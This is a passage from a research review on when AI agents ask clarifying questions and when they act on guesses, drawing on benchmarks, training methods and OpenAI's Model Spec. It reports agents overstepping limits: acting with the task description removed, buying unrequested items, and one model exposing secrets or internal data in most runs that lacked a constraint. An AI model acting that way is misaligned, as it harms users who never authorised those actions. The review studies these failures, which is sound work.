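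DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). The harnesses' built-in instructions may explain some of this, but the experiment compared whole harnesses and can't isolate the cause. Most of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw. Without it, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of harness.

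A figure for how often GPT-5.6 Sol asks questions is therefore incomplete unless it names the software the model ran in. If the foundation bought its assistant from a different supplier, the director might get several times as many questions from the same model.

How often agents asked also depended on the kind of gap. They asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and 13.2% when it was ambiguous, as with "strongest". They asked in only 4.9% when a constraint was missing, such as the rule about relatives of staff. An agent can proceed without knowing a constraint, but it has nothing obvious to do without a goal.

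If every question the agents asked had received a complete answer, which is a generous assumption, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. An agent can't realistically ask about every rule its user might have, so it seems harsh to count all the missing-constraint cases as failures to ask. But some of the missing rules were easy to guess. A careful employee who found a file of credentials would probably check before using it, yet GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness exposed secrets or internal data in 134 of 141 runs with a missing constraint.

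### Filling the gap from habit

An agent that writes research reports has more ways to fill a gap in its instructions than one that completes web forms, since it can search for whatever seems relevant. Wen and colleagues first studied what people leave out when they use such an agent. From two weeks of conversations by three junior researchers, they picked out those in which someone had rewritten a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. This was most often scope, such as a time period or place (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

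These are real requests, so they are better evidence of what people omit than a model's imitation of a retired person. But they come from only three people, and only from conversations that had already gone wrong. Wen and colleagues also used them to study what people left out rather than how often the agent asked.

They then removed the same kinds of information from existing research questions, for instance by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Three agents answered both the full and the shortened versions. Most often, all three failed to detect that anything was missing. When they detected a gap, they usually stated an assumption and went on to write the report.

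Removing scope or technical terms generally made the reports less useful for the original question, but there was no clear increase in citations that failed to support their claims. A director who asked for research on "help for struggling families" when she wanted evidence about cash grants could therefore get an accurate, well-sourced report on food banks, and checking its citations would not reveal the misunderstanding.

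To see how the agents filled the gaps, Wen and colleagues checked whether the words in each search came from the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had found. With shortened questions, fewer words came from the user and more had no visible source. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the agents relied on what they had learned in training.

That is plausible, although the measure would have moved in this direction even if the agent had guessed every missing word correctly, because a word the user leaves out no longer counts as coming from the user. But the reports did get worse, so the guesses were often wrong.

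Reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from unaware agents in three of the four conditions. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions. Wen and colleagues point out that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, where any guess is likely to fail. The researchers also scored only the first report, so the comparison leaves out any correction a user might make after reading the assumption.

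### When the whole task is missing

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, went further and removed the entire task description. At 400 points partway through tasks in three text-based settings (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop), they replaced the description with "xxxx" and left the record of earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions unchanged. They told five models that they could either act or ask the user a question, and collected ten responses from each model at each point.

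GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 94.6% in the shop and 36.7% in the laboratory. The laboratory had a command for looking up the task, and the researchers counted its use as asking, which may partly explain the lower figure. The smaller Qwen models acted without asking more than 90% of the time in all three settings.

The models mostly acted when the next step looked obvious. For example, if an agent has picked up a phone and carried it to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. At such points in the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. It seems to have asked mainly when it didn't know how to continue, rather than when it didn't know what the work was for.

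Some models acknowledged that the requirements were missing but acted anyway. In the shop, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did this in 920 of the 960 responses in which it acted. A model acting as judge found that all 920 actions depended on the missing goal. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal. It had just selected grey for some curtains, so it reasoned that the user must want grey ("otherwise why click it?") and bought them.

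This is stronger evidence than Su and Cardie's of knowing without asking, because the acknowledgement and the action appear in the same response. The researchers also told the models explicitly that they could ask.

The earlier actions were real evidence about the task, because they came from agents that knew it. A person who took over a half-finished order from a colleague might also conclude that the customer wanted grey. But Qwen3.5-Plus could have checked before paying, and most buyers would prefer that to receiving curtains they didn't want.

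Real users don't send an assistant "xxxx", so these percentages don't measure how often agents ignore ordinary gaps. The same reasoning could still mislead the director's assistant. If it sorted three hundred applications by debt just to get started, it could later treat that order as evidence that "strongest" means neediest. Liu and colleagues suspect that training encourages agents to follow such cues (see "What teaches a model when to ask?").

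### Simulated users and their inventions

Of these tests, only PersonaCUABench included replies to the questions, which came from simulated users. Li and colleagues found that 78% of these replies added details that were not in the original task, and 9% contradicted it. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and succeeded.

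The researchers also reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. Task completion on the characters' requests barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the complete original instruction, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five of those runs went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five, the simulated user had replied with a new condition, such as wanting a message before the agent hired anyone.

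This doesn't show that asking is useless or harmful. The researchers had told the simulated user to answer in character whenever the task didn't settle the matter, so many of the "invented" details were there by design. Real people also have wishes that they mention only when someone asks. If the director replied, "Need, and please show me the list before you contact anybody", an assistant that waited for her approval would serve her well, but it would fail if scored against her original instruction, because it hadn't contacted anybody.

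A real user would be less likely to invent the wrong year. Someone who wanted the 2024 figures would usually know it, and might notice the problem when the agent reported that there was no data for 2026. The 78% includes both wishes a real user might have and errors only a simulated user would make, and researchers would have to separate the two to learn how much a question helps.

Simulated users differ from people in other ways. Li and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced the simulated customers in another benchmark with 451 real people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real ones, and they gave more complete information at the start, so agents tested on them would have less missing information to ask about.

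The characters in PersonaCUABench also started with a full checklist of what would satisfy them. They could forget to mention a requirement but couldn't be undecided about one, so an agent that did well with them might still do badly with an undecided director.

### Few answer keys for values

Using the full instruction as the answer key works for a date or a file name, but less well when users could reasonably want different things. In one PersonaCUABench run, the original task named three businesses, but the character asked for a gym nearby. The agent found one and the character was satisfied, but the agent failed every requirement because that gym wasn't one of the three businesses.

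Almost all the items in these tests also concern facts or practical details. Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions mostly leave unclear which year, place, version or namesake the user means. Most AM-Bench tasks concern things like file permissions, transcripts and reports. A model might ask which Ben Stone someone means but never ask what makes a household deserving. Or it might guess at dates but ask about moral questions because it treats them as sensitive. These results don't show which is more likely.

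The items closest to "strongest" are those from which Wen and colleagues removed a preference, since a preference could be a criterion for judging the options. They removed a preference from 150 items, scope from 477, and a technical term from 409. Removing a preference usually lowered scores less than the other removals did, and often not significantly. But the category also included requests about format, such as a table or a detailed comparison. Leaving out a table does little harm to a report, so a small average effect could hide a few cases in which the agent judged everything by the wrong standard.

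A better test would have several people give the same instruction and mean different things by it, and would score each result by what that person wanted. PersonaCUABench comes fairly close, because four characters request each task and then rate the result from 1 to 5. Among runs where the agent met every original requirement, it got the top rating in 84.1% of those with the original instruction but only 62.7% of those with a character's request. Scoring against the original instruction alone would miss that difference.

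The simulated user's ratings are a weak substitute for real opinions. Two human annotators rated a sample of the same conversations, and their ratings exactly matched the simulated user's in only about 37% of cases, though nearly 80% were within one point. For a hardship fund, the researchers would need actual directors who had each read enough applications to know which twenty they would have picked.

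## What teaches a model when to ask?

Whether a language model asks a question or goes ahead usually depends on a tendency it acquired in training, not on a calculation of what the question is worth. During training, a person or a program scores the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model's threshold for asking therefore depends on somebody's decision about what should score highly.

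### Rating one reply at a time

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. The developer trains a reward model to predict these rankings, then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a rater sees the director's instruction and two possible replies. One is a shortlist of twenty names with a reason for each, and the other is the question "Do you mean greatest need, or best use of the money?" The rater isn't the director and never sees her answer or the better shortlist that might follow, so the list looks like finished work and the question looks like a delay. Even a rater who suspected that "strongest" was ambiguous would have to guess how the conversation would continue.

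In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models so often answer straight away because they are trained on ratings of single replies. Their evidence is indirect. They used a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to choose among several clarifying questions. Training on its choices raised one language model's score by 2.4 points and changed the scores of two others by less than a point. So ratings of single replies seem to be a poor guide to which question is useful. This doesn't show that such ratings taught models to answer instead of asking, because the reward model only compared questions with one another.

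Agents may have learned the same habit in another way. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes current agents as largely "optimized for autonomous execution". If an agent is rewarded for finishing tasks and nobody is there to answer its questions, training gives it no reward for asking. That would fit the behaviour of the agents Liu and colleagues tested, which kept working after losing the description of their task.

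### Rating what the question leads to

Zhang and colleagues proposed letting the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone rates the first response. An annotator sees a request and several possible first responses, some questions and some direct answers. The annotator replies to each question according to how they read the request, and the model then gives its final answer. The annotator prefers whichever first response led to the answer they expected. Several annotators with different readings do this for the same request, and a response's score is the share of them who got the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

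The researchers tested the method on factual questions with simulated users, one for each answer that human annotators had accepted. The test set had 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. They first trained three small language models that always asked a question before answering. These models scored between 33 and 37 out of 100 on how well their final answers matched the expected ones, 4 to 6 points more than the same models trained with the single-reply reward model.

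Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering agreed with the human labels of "ambiguous" or "unambiguous" 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. It was better at judging when a direct answer would be right, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choice. This is to be expected, because the training rewarded good outcomes, not agreement with people about ambiguity. However ambiguous the request was, the model scored no better for asking if it couldn't have used the reply, so the threshold it learned depends partly on its own abilities.

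Whether a model learns to ask also depends on how the researchers combine the annotators' views. Suppose nine out of ten directors want a list based on need and one wants a list based on the best use of the money. A list based on need satisfies nine of them. A question satisfies all ten if the model uses their replies well, so it wins by ten to nine under this scoring. If the directors voted instead, the nine who wanted a list based on need would presumably prefer to get it at once, and the question would lose by nine to one. Zhang and colleagues criticise the common practice of reducing annotators' judgments to a majority choice for roughly this reason. The tenth director can still lose out under their own scoring. If the model mishandles 15% of replies, a question satisfies 8.5 directors on average, and the list based on need wins.

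*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several other methods that judge a question by what follows it. ACT, which appeared shortly before Zhang and colleagues' paper, built its comparisons from simulated conversations with the current model and refreshed them as the model changed. CollabLLM, which followed in 2025, included later turns of the conversation in its rewards.

### A bonus for asking about ambiguous queries

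*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method with separate rewards for how to ask and when to ask. In one example, a user with a table of company accounts asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

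The reward for how to ask measures how much the user's reply helped. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the model and check what probability it gives to the correct answer y*, first with the user's reply in the conversation and then with the reply removed:

IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without it).

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, IG is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers cap IG at 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so this question would earn about 0.42, while a question whose reply added nothing would earn about zero. The copy has to be frozen so that the measure doesn't change during training. When the researchers let the changing model score its own questions, it learned to ask for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% for the standard version.

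The reward for when to ask is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous.

| Label | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that a query is labeled "ambiguous". With these four numbers, the average bonus is 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) for asking and −0.3q for not asking, so asking has the higher average bonus when q is above one third. If the bonus for not asking about a query labeled unambiguous were +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half. The model also gets a reward for its final answer, which can shift its choice in either direction. But the bonus doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the threshold is the same for a query about a bank holiday as for one about an eviction.

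In a test on 1,952 queries about financial reports, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus asked clarifying questions for 87.3% of the ambiguous queries and 26.0% of the clear ones. Without the bonus, it asked for 17.1% and 3.6%. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the queries that prompted a question from the model trained with the bonus were clear. Each figure comes from a single training run.

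When the researchers removed both special rewards and scored only the final answer, the model asked a clarifying question about 8.7% of the ambiguous queries, even though it had a simulated user to ask and would have scored better by asking more. This complicates the explanation based on raters who never see the next turn, because this training included the next turn and the model still mostly answered without asking. The model probably asked so rarely at the start that the reward had few useful questions to reinforce. After an earlier stage of training on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, it still never asked on the test queries.

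The researchers acknowledge that the bonus "inherits annotator judgements of what counts as ambiguous" from the labelled datasets, and that a model may behave unevenly towards groups of people who phrase things differently. They advise anyone deploying such a model to adjust the size of the bonus on their own data, but this wouldn't correct a wrong label. If annotators who had never worked for a charity marked "shortlist the twenty strongest applications" as clear, training would penalise the model for asking what "strongest" meant.

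The simulated user also matters. In the main experiments, GPT-4o played the user, with access to the user's exact intent. The researchers also tried a much weaker model in that role. In eight cases they checked by hand, only one of its replies fitted the intended meaning, and the model trained with it asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. A model apparently learns to ask less if asking doesn't get it a useful reply. That could be a reason to include undecided people in training, since a model trained only with users whose intentions are settled may keep asking open questions of directors who can't answer them. But CIGAsk can't currently do this, because its first reward needs a correct answer y*, which doesn't yet exist for an undecided director.

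### Choosing what to ask about

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about bug reports before a separate coding agent tries to fix the bug. To find out what is worth asking, two of the authors read experts' notes on 112 reports that lacked important information and sorted the gaps into six categories. The categories included error information, such as the message the software displayed when it failed, and expected behaviour, or what the software should have done.

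Next, the researchers had GPT-5 remove different categories of information from complete reports. The coding agent succeeded on 23.7% of the 700 incomplete reports, compared with 43.8% of the complete versions. The researchers used these results to estimate how much each category contributed to success, then used the estimates as weights in the training reward. Error information had a weight of 0.340 and expected behaviour had a weight of 0.105.

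CLARITI's reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores: the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, the share the user could answer, and the average weight of the categories the questions belong to. If a set does badly enough on one score, it gets nothing for the later ones. Another language model scores the questions, and counts a question as answerable if the answer appears in the original, complete report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might know more or less than they wrote in the report.

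On 250 incomplete reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without any clarification. It fixed 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked 3.0. With complete reports, it fixed 41.6%. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three bugs, so its main achievement is matching a much larger model with about 40% fewer questions. Leaving the answerability score out of training reduced success to 24.4%, and leaving out the relevance score reduced it to 32.0%. Even with both scores, only 37% of CLARITI's questions counted as answerable by the user, about the same as for GPT-5.

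Of the six categories, expected behaviour is the closest to what the principal wants, but it has less than a third of the weight of error information. As a result, 16.7% of CLARITI's questions were about expected behaviour, compared with 21.5% of GPT-5's. This may be sensible for fixing bugs, because the researchers counted a bug as fixed if the software passed the project's tests, and whoever wrote those tests had already decided what the software should do. Nobody has written such tests for a good shortlist, so a model trained in this way might ask the director which file format the applications are in and never ask what makes an application strong.

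The reward uses the weights to three decimal places, but they are less certain than that precision implies. The confidence intervals for the categories overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the order as a trend, not a statistically reliable ranking.

### Comparing a question with going ahead

An agent that asks a question and then succeeds might have succeeded without asking. To measure whether a question helped, CLEAT, the method from Huang and colleagues, runs two versions of the same conversation from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. In one version the agent asks about a particular thing, and in the other it continues as it otherwise would have. The average difference in final score is the value of the question. A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the system asks whenever the prediction is above zero.

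Huang and colleagues give the example of two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the latest acceptable arrival time would help to choose between the flights, while asking which airline the traveller prefers would only reveal something about the traveller. The value of a question also depends on how well the agent uses the reply, because an agent that ignores every reply gains nothing from asking. The researchers therefore train the agent and the predicting model together. When they stopped updating the predictions partway through, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

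A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In a travel planning setting, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. In two others, its lead was under one point, which is less than the variation between training runs.

The researchers say that the threshold of zero follows from their definition of a question's value, and that they didn't tune it. Zero is the right threshold only if the score already includes the burden on the user, and they set this burden to zero unless the benchmark specified one. In the first version of the hardship fund calculation, guessing lost 8 minutes on average and a question took 10, so an assistant that counted the burden as zero would ask when it shouldn't. Limits on conversation length can discourage questions in such tests, because each question leaves the agent fewer turns to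 do the work, but they don't measure how much the director values her time.

CLEAT also doesn't learn which readings exist or how to word a question. One fixed component lists things to ask about, such as a travel date or a budget, and another turns the chosen item into a question. The designers of these components chose the options and wording, so training affects only which question the agent picks and how it uses the reply.

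*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a benchmark that makes the decisions about relevance easier to see. It turns ordinary questions with known answers into conversations with explicit checkpoints. In one half of the benchmark, the request lacks important information, and in the other half it contains a false premise. A judge grades the final answer and plays the user where necessary. The researchers then train with a reward based on structured rubrics that set out what a good response should do. They report better accuracy and closer adherence to the rubrics.

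Closer adherence shows that a model has learned its rubric, but not that the rubric covered the right things. A rubric for the director's instruction might give credit for asking what "strongest" means but leave out the spread across regions. Training would then give the model no incentive to ask about regions, and nobody could detect the omission from its score.

Rubrics measure something that a score for the final answer misses. On the half of AskBench with missing information, CLEAT gave the right answer in 48.4% of tasks but resolved every required point in only 34.9%. So in at least one task in eight, it answered correctly without resolving every required point. Those lucky or well-informed guesses would count as good behaviour if only right answers were rewarded.

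### Separating the decision from the work

A system's design, as well as a model's training, can change how often the model asks. *Ask or Assume?* describes a coding system that separates detecting missing information from writing the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of software problems that lacked important details, while a standard single agent using the same model solved 61.2%. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

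So the same model can be much better at noticing gaps in an instruction when that is a separate task. This suggests that models ask less often partly because they are doing the work at the same time. Using several agents also usually takes more computation, which may explain part of the improvement.

This arrangement might appeal to the director mainly because it makes the threshold for asking easier to find. Nobody can read that threshold off the billions of numbers in a trained model, but a developer who has one component decide when to ask must tell it what counts as a gap, and the foundation could read those instructions or request changes to them.

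### What OpenAI's rules say

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) discusses what could go wrong when an assistant takes actions, such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

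This names the right consideration, but when a model asks depends almost entirely on how it interprets "as appropriate". One model could ask before it sorts the files into folders and another only before it deletes something, and both would be following the rule. OpenAI has to settle the difference in training, through the examples it chooses and the responses it rewards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes from an August 2026 update to the Spec, and none of them mentions when to ask.

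The rule is also only a default. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 edition treated stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as guidelines, which OpenAI said can be overridden by users and the businesses that build on its models. A foundation's supplier could therefore tell the assistant never to ask. If neither the supplier nor the director gives instructions about asking, the assistant uses the threshold it learned in OpenAI's training.

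A published rule also doesn't establish how a model behaves. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec "a north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and say that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to bring them closer to it. In the tests in the previous section, OpenAI's models asked clarifying questions from almost never to about half the time, depending on the model, the task and the software.

### Learning from users' reactions

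A developer could reply that it doesn't need to choose a threshold. It could record how millions of users react when the model asks a clarifying question and when it doesn't, and train the model to do what they prefer. The threshold would then reflect the users' values rather than the developer's.

This approach has much in its favor. Users know better than a developer how annoying a question is and how bad a wrong guess would be. Their reactions would also be better evidence than the dataset labels, simulated users and judgments of other language models that the methods above mostly rely on.

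But the average burden of a question may not match any one director's. Suppose that guessing at "strongest" has an expected loss of 8 minutes for every director. Half of them would lose 2 minutes to a question, because they have the assistant open all day. The other half would lose 20, because they read its messages between meetings. Asking is better for the first half and guessing is better for the second. The average burden is 11 minutes, which is more than 8, so a model trained on the average would ask none of them. The directors with the assistant open would then lose 6 more minutes each time, on average, than if it had asked.

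People who interpret an instruction in an unusual way are also served badly, as they were in Park and colleagues' model. A director who means "best use of the money" may complain about every shortlist, but if nine others are content, the training will still favour guessing rather than asking.

A model can still learn that people who write in a certain way, or who have corrected it before, tend to want questions. This would help the director with the unusual reading if something in the conversation distinguished her from other users. Otherwise, the model would make the same guess for her as for everyone else. The model may also rely on signs that have little to do with what a person wants, such as how formal their English is. The unevenness that Li, Wu and Meng warn about would then affect whom the model asks.

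The developer still has to decide which reactions to collect. If the director rates the shortlist as soon as it arrives, she is in much the same position as the rater who saw only one reply. Her rating would be better informed after her trustees had discussed the shortlist, but few users would come back weeks later to give one.

The three hundred households give no ratings. If the assistant guesses wrongly and the courier loses his grant, his loss enters the training data only if the director notices it and cares. A developer could penalize harm to people outside the conversation, as CIGAsk penalizes failing to ask about an ambiguous query, but the developer would have to choose the size of the penalty.

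## What does asking too often cost?

Even a question worth asking has drawbacks. *LHAW* lists three: the person has to stop other work to answer, the task may stall until they reply, and too many questions make people lose confidence in the agent. More answers than the agent needs can also confuse it, and people who get questions all day may start replying without thinking.

Asking too often burdens other people as well as the director. If the assistant asks her on Monday what "strongest" means and she replies on Thursday, three hundred households may wait three more days.

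### Cheap and costly interruptions

*LHAW* tested whether an agent asks fewer questions when it believes they burden the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 tasks with missing information, three times each, and could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. When told nothing about the user, the agent asked 186 questions and scored 23.3 points higher than when it couldn't ask. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7.

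So the agent took the note into account, and the extra questions helped less as their number grew. Going from 124 to 186 questions added about 0.11 points per extra question, while going from 186 to 266 added only about 0.03.

The user in the experiment was simulated, though, and lost nothing by answering questions. The researchers also did not count the time a user spends answering, so the results show what an agent loses by asking less but not what the user gains.

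The note about the executive also included instructions for the agent to interrupt only to prevent a "factual failure" and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Neither reading of "strongest" is a factual mistake, so an assistant that took such a note literally might interrupt the director about a missing budget figure but choose between need and usefulness without asking.

Models also differ in how much each question helps them. When they could ask questions, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both raised their completion rates on these tasks by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

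### Poor questions in web search

Web search researchers have tested clarifying questions on real people. *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) examined whether users are willing and able to answer them, and found that the answers were sometimes unreliable. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that poor and mediocre questions did harm, and suggested that people might do better with no question at all.

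*Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, studied the effects of these questions over whole search sessions. Its 89 participants completed 241 sessions on four topics, such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. For the holiday topic, a good question asked which Bellevue the person meant and listed five, including the right one. A poor question asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Some participants saw no questions, some saw questions of only one quality, and others saw a question after every search, with the quality varying.

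| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated helpful (%) | Correct results saved | Length of session (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25 | 1.86 | 67 |
| Poor only | 3.00 | 22 | 2.17 | 69 |
| Middling only | 3.63 | 50 | 1.58 | 56 |
| Good only | 3.65 | 72 | 2.96 | 90 |

Poor questions made people less satisfied, but they still saved about as many correct results as people who saw no questions. But they saved fewer from a page with a good question when the question just before it was poor, an average of 0.32 compared with 0.65 when the previous question was also good. People who got a question after every search saved 1.2 to 1.4 correct results per minute, compared with 1.7 for people who got none and 2.0 for those who got only good ones.

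These differences are uncertain. Results varied a lot from person to person, and judging by the percentages, only about two dozen sessions had all poor questions and about as many had all good ones. The two studies also had conflicting results for middling questions, which went with higher satisfaction in this one.

A poor question from an agent probably does more harm than one from a search engine. The searchers could ignore a question and scroll down to the results, and they clicked on only 26% of the poor questions, compared with 63% of the good ones. If the director ignores her assistant's question, she may not get a shortlist.

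Poor questions are also harder to identify in advance. The searchers' tasks specified which Bellevue was meant, so the researchers knew that a question about a hospital in New York was useless. But whether a question about regions is useless depends on what the director cares about.

### When answers get in the way

Getting more answers can make an agent's work worse, even though it should give the agent more information. Deng, Li and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), using customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A small language model monitored the agent's work and could ask a simulated customer questions, up to a limit the researchers varied.

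The agent completed about 15% of the tasks without asking questions and over 21% with a moderate limit on questions. At higher limits, its success rate levelled off or fell. The average number of steps per task fell from 26.5 with a limit of 6 questions to 23.6 with a limit of 16, then rose to 25.1 with an even higher limit.

Deng and colleagues blame "context pollution". Every question and reply stays in the text the agent reads before its next step, so a customer's trivial answers sit beside the important ones. If the director has answered eleven questions about date formats and the order of surnames, the agent is more likely to miss her remark about regional balance.

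The explanation is plausible, but the fall is weak evidence for it. The fall was clearest on the airline tasks, and there were only 50 of them. In another test, the same agent completed 18% of tasks when it had the customer's full instructions from the start. It's odd that asking a series of questions led to a better result than that. Perhaps the agent copes better with details that arrive one at a time, as the researchers suggest, but some of the rise to 21% may be chance.

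A comparison across five agents is more convincing. With no questions, the agents completed 23.6% of tasks. When an ordinary model asked 2.6 questions per task, they completed 23.0%. When a smaller model trained to ask only informative questions asked 1.2 per task, they completed 27.3%. The usefulness of the questions therefore seems to matter more than their number.

### Early and late answers

How much a delay hurts depends on what the assistant does in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. They also ran each task with the full instruction and with the information missing throughout, for more than 6,000 runs in total. The agents couldn't ask for anything, so the results show the value of an answer at each point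 rather than the agents' skill at asking.

The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tool use) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Source of data (tool use) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal (code repair) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
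| Constraint (code repair) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the work as at the start, but hardly at all by halfway. This is probably because an agent with the wrong goal takes most of its later steps for the wrong purpose. An answer about where to find the data lost its value more gradually.

The paper's figures don't generally support the claim in its summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. In code repair, even very late answers about goals and constraints helped, and in the tool-use tasks a late answer about the goal made almost no difference. Only a very late answer about the source of data looks harmful, and that comparison is based on 28 combinations of task and model.

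"Strongest applications" is missing a constraint rather than a goal, so the assistant doesn't necessarily have to ask about it at once. Gulati and colleagues took their categories from *LHAW*, which classifies a similar phrase, "List top customers", as missing a constraint. In code repair, answers about constraints lost value slowly. In the tool-use tasks, agents did equally badly with or without the constraint, so we can't tell from those tasks when to supply it.

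For the director, the important point is probably the first step the assistant can't undo, such as sending a rejection. The assistant can rescore three hundred applications in minutes.

Asking early would also mean asking many unnecessary questions. Before the assistant has read the applications, it doesn't know whether ranking by need and ranking by best use of the money would give different lists, or that seventeen of the twenty neediest households live in one city. It would have to ask about every difference that might matter. If it waits until it has a draft, it can ask fewer and better questions, provided it hasn't told any applicants the result.

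When agents could choose when to ask, they tended to ask midway or not at all. In 300 sessions of office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Careless replies

Hospital staff and computer users often dismiss frequent warnings without reading them, a habit known in hospitals as alert fatigue. A director who gets a dozen questions a day might start treating them the same way.

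There is little direct evidence that people do this with questions about meaning. The closest result here comes from a study by Zou and colleagues, in which searchers clicked more on the first question in a session than on later ones. They may have been losing interest in questions, or just needed less help by then.

The comparison with warnings fits best when a question can be answered with a yes. People can dismiss most warnings with the same click every time, and a director can approve "Shall I rank by need?" just as automatically, or the short summary for approval that Herd called trivial overhead. A yes doesn't answer "Need or best use of the money?", so a director who isn't paying attention has to pick one, perhaps whichever comes first.

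This difference affects how careless the director's answers can be before asking is worse than guessing. In the earlier calculation, asking had a loss of 1 and guessing "need" had an expected loss of 2, from a 20% chance of losing 10. Suppose the director answers carelessly a fraction h of the time. If she always says yes to "Shall I rank by need?" when she is careless, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 2h, which is worse than guessing once h is above one half. If she picks at random between need and best use, half of her careless answers are wrong, so the expected loss is 1 + 5h, which is worse than guessing once h is above one fifth.

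Random picks do more damage because they replace a guess that was usually right. But an automatic yes is harder to detect because it looks like agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that people applied less scrutiny after answering questions, and an automatic yes adds to this effect because the director now has a record of approving the list.

The cost term in the value-of-information rule usually treats each question separately. But when questions become routine, a trivial one on Monday can lead to a worse answer to an important one on Friday. An assistant that confirms every detail may seem to respect the director's authority while making her answers less reliable.

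### Limits on questions

One way to protect a person's attention is an interruption budget, a limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested budgets of one to three questions with eight models in four kinds of customer service. Since questions are not equally tiring, they also calculated an attention cost for each conversation:

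A = Σ (1 + e + w), summing over the questions.

Here e measures how hard the question is to read, from 0 (easy) to 1 (very hard), and w measures how avoidable it was, from 0 (well worth asking) to 1 (avoidable). The penalty is 1 for a clear and necessary question and 3 for a confusing and pointless one. A language model assigned the scores.

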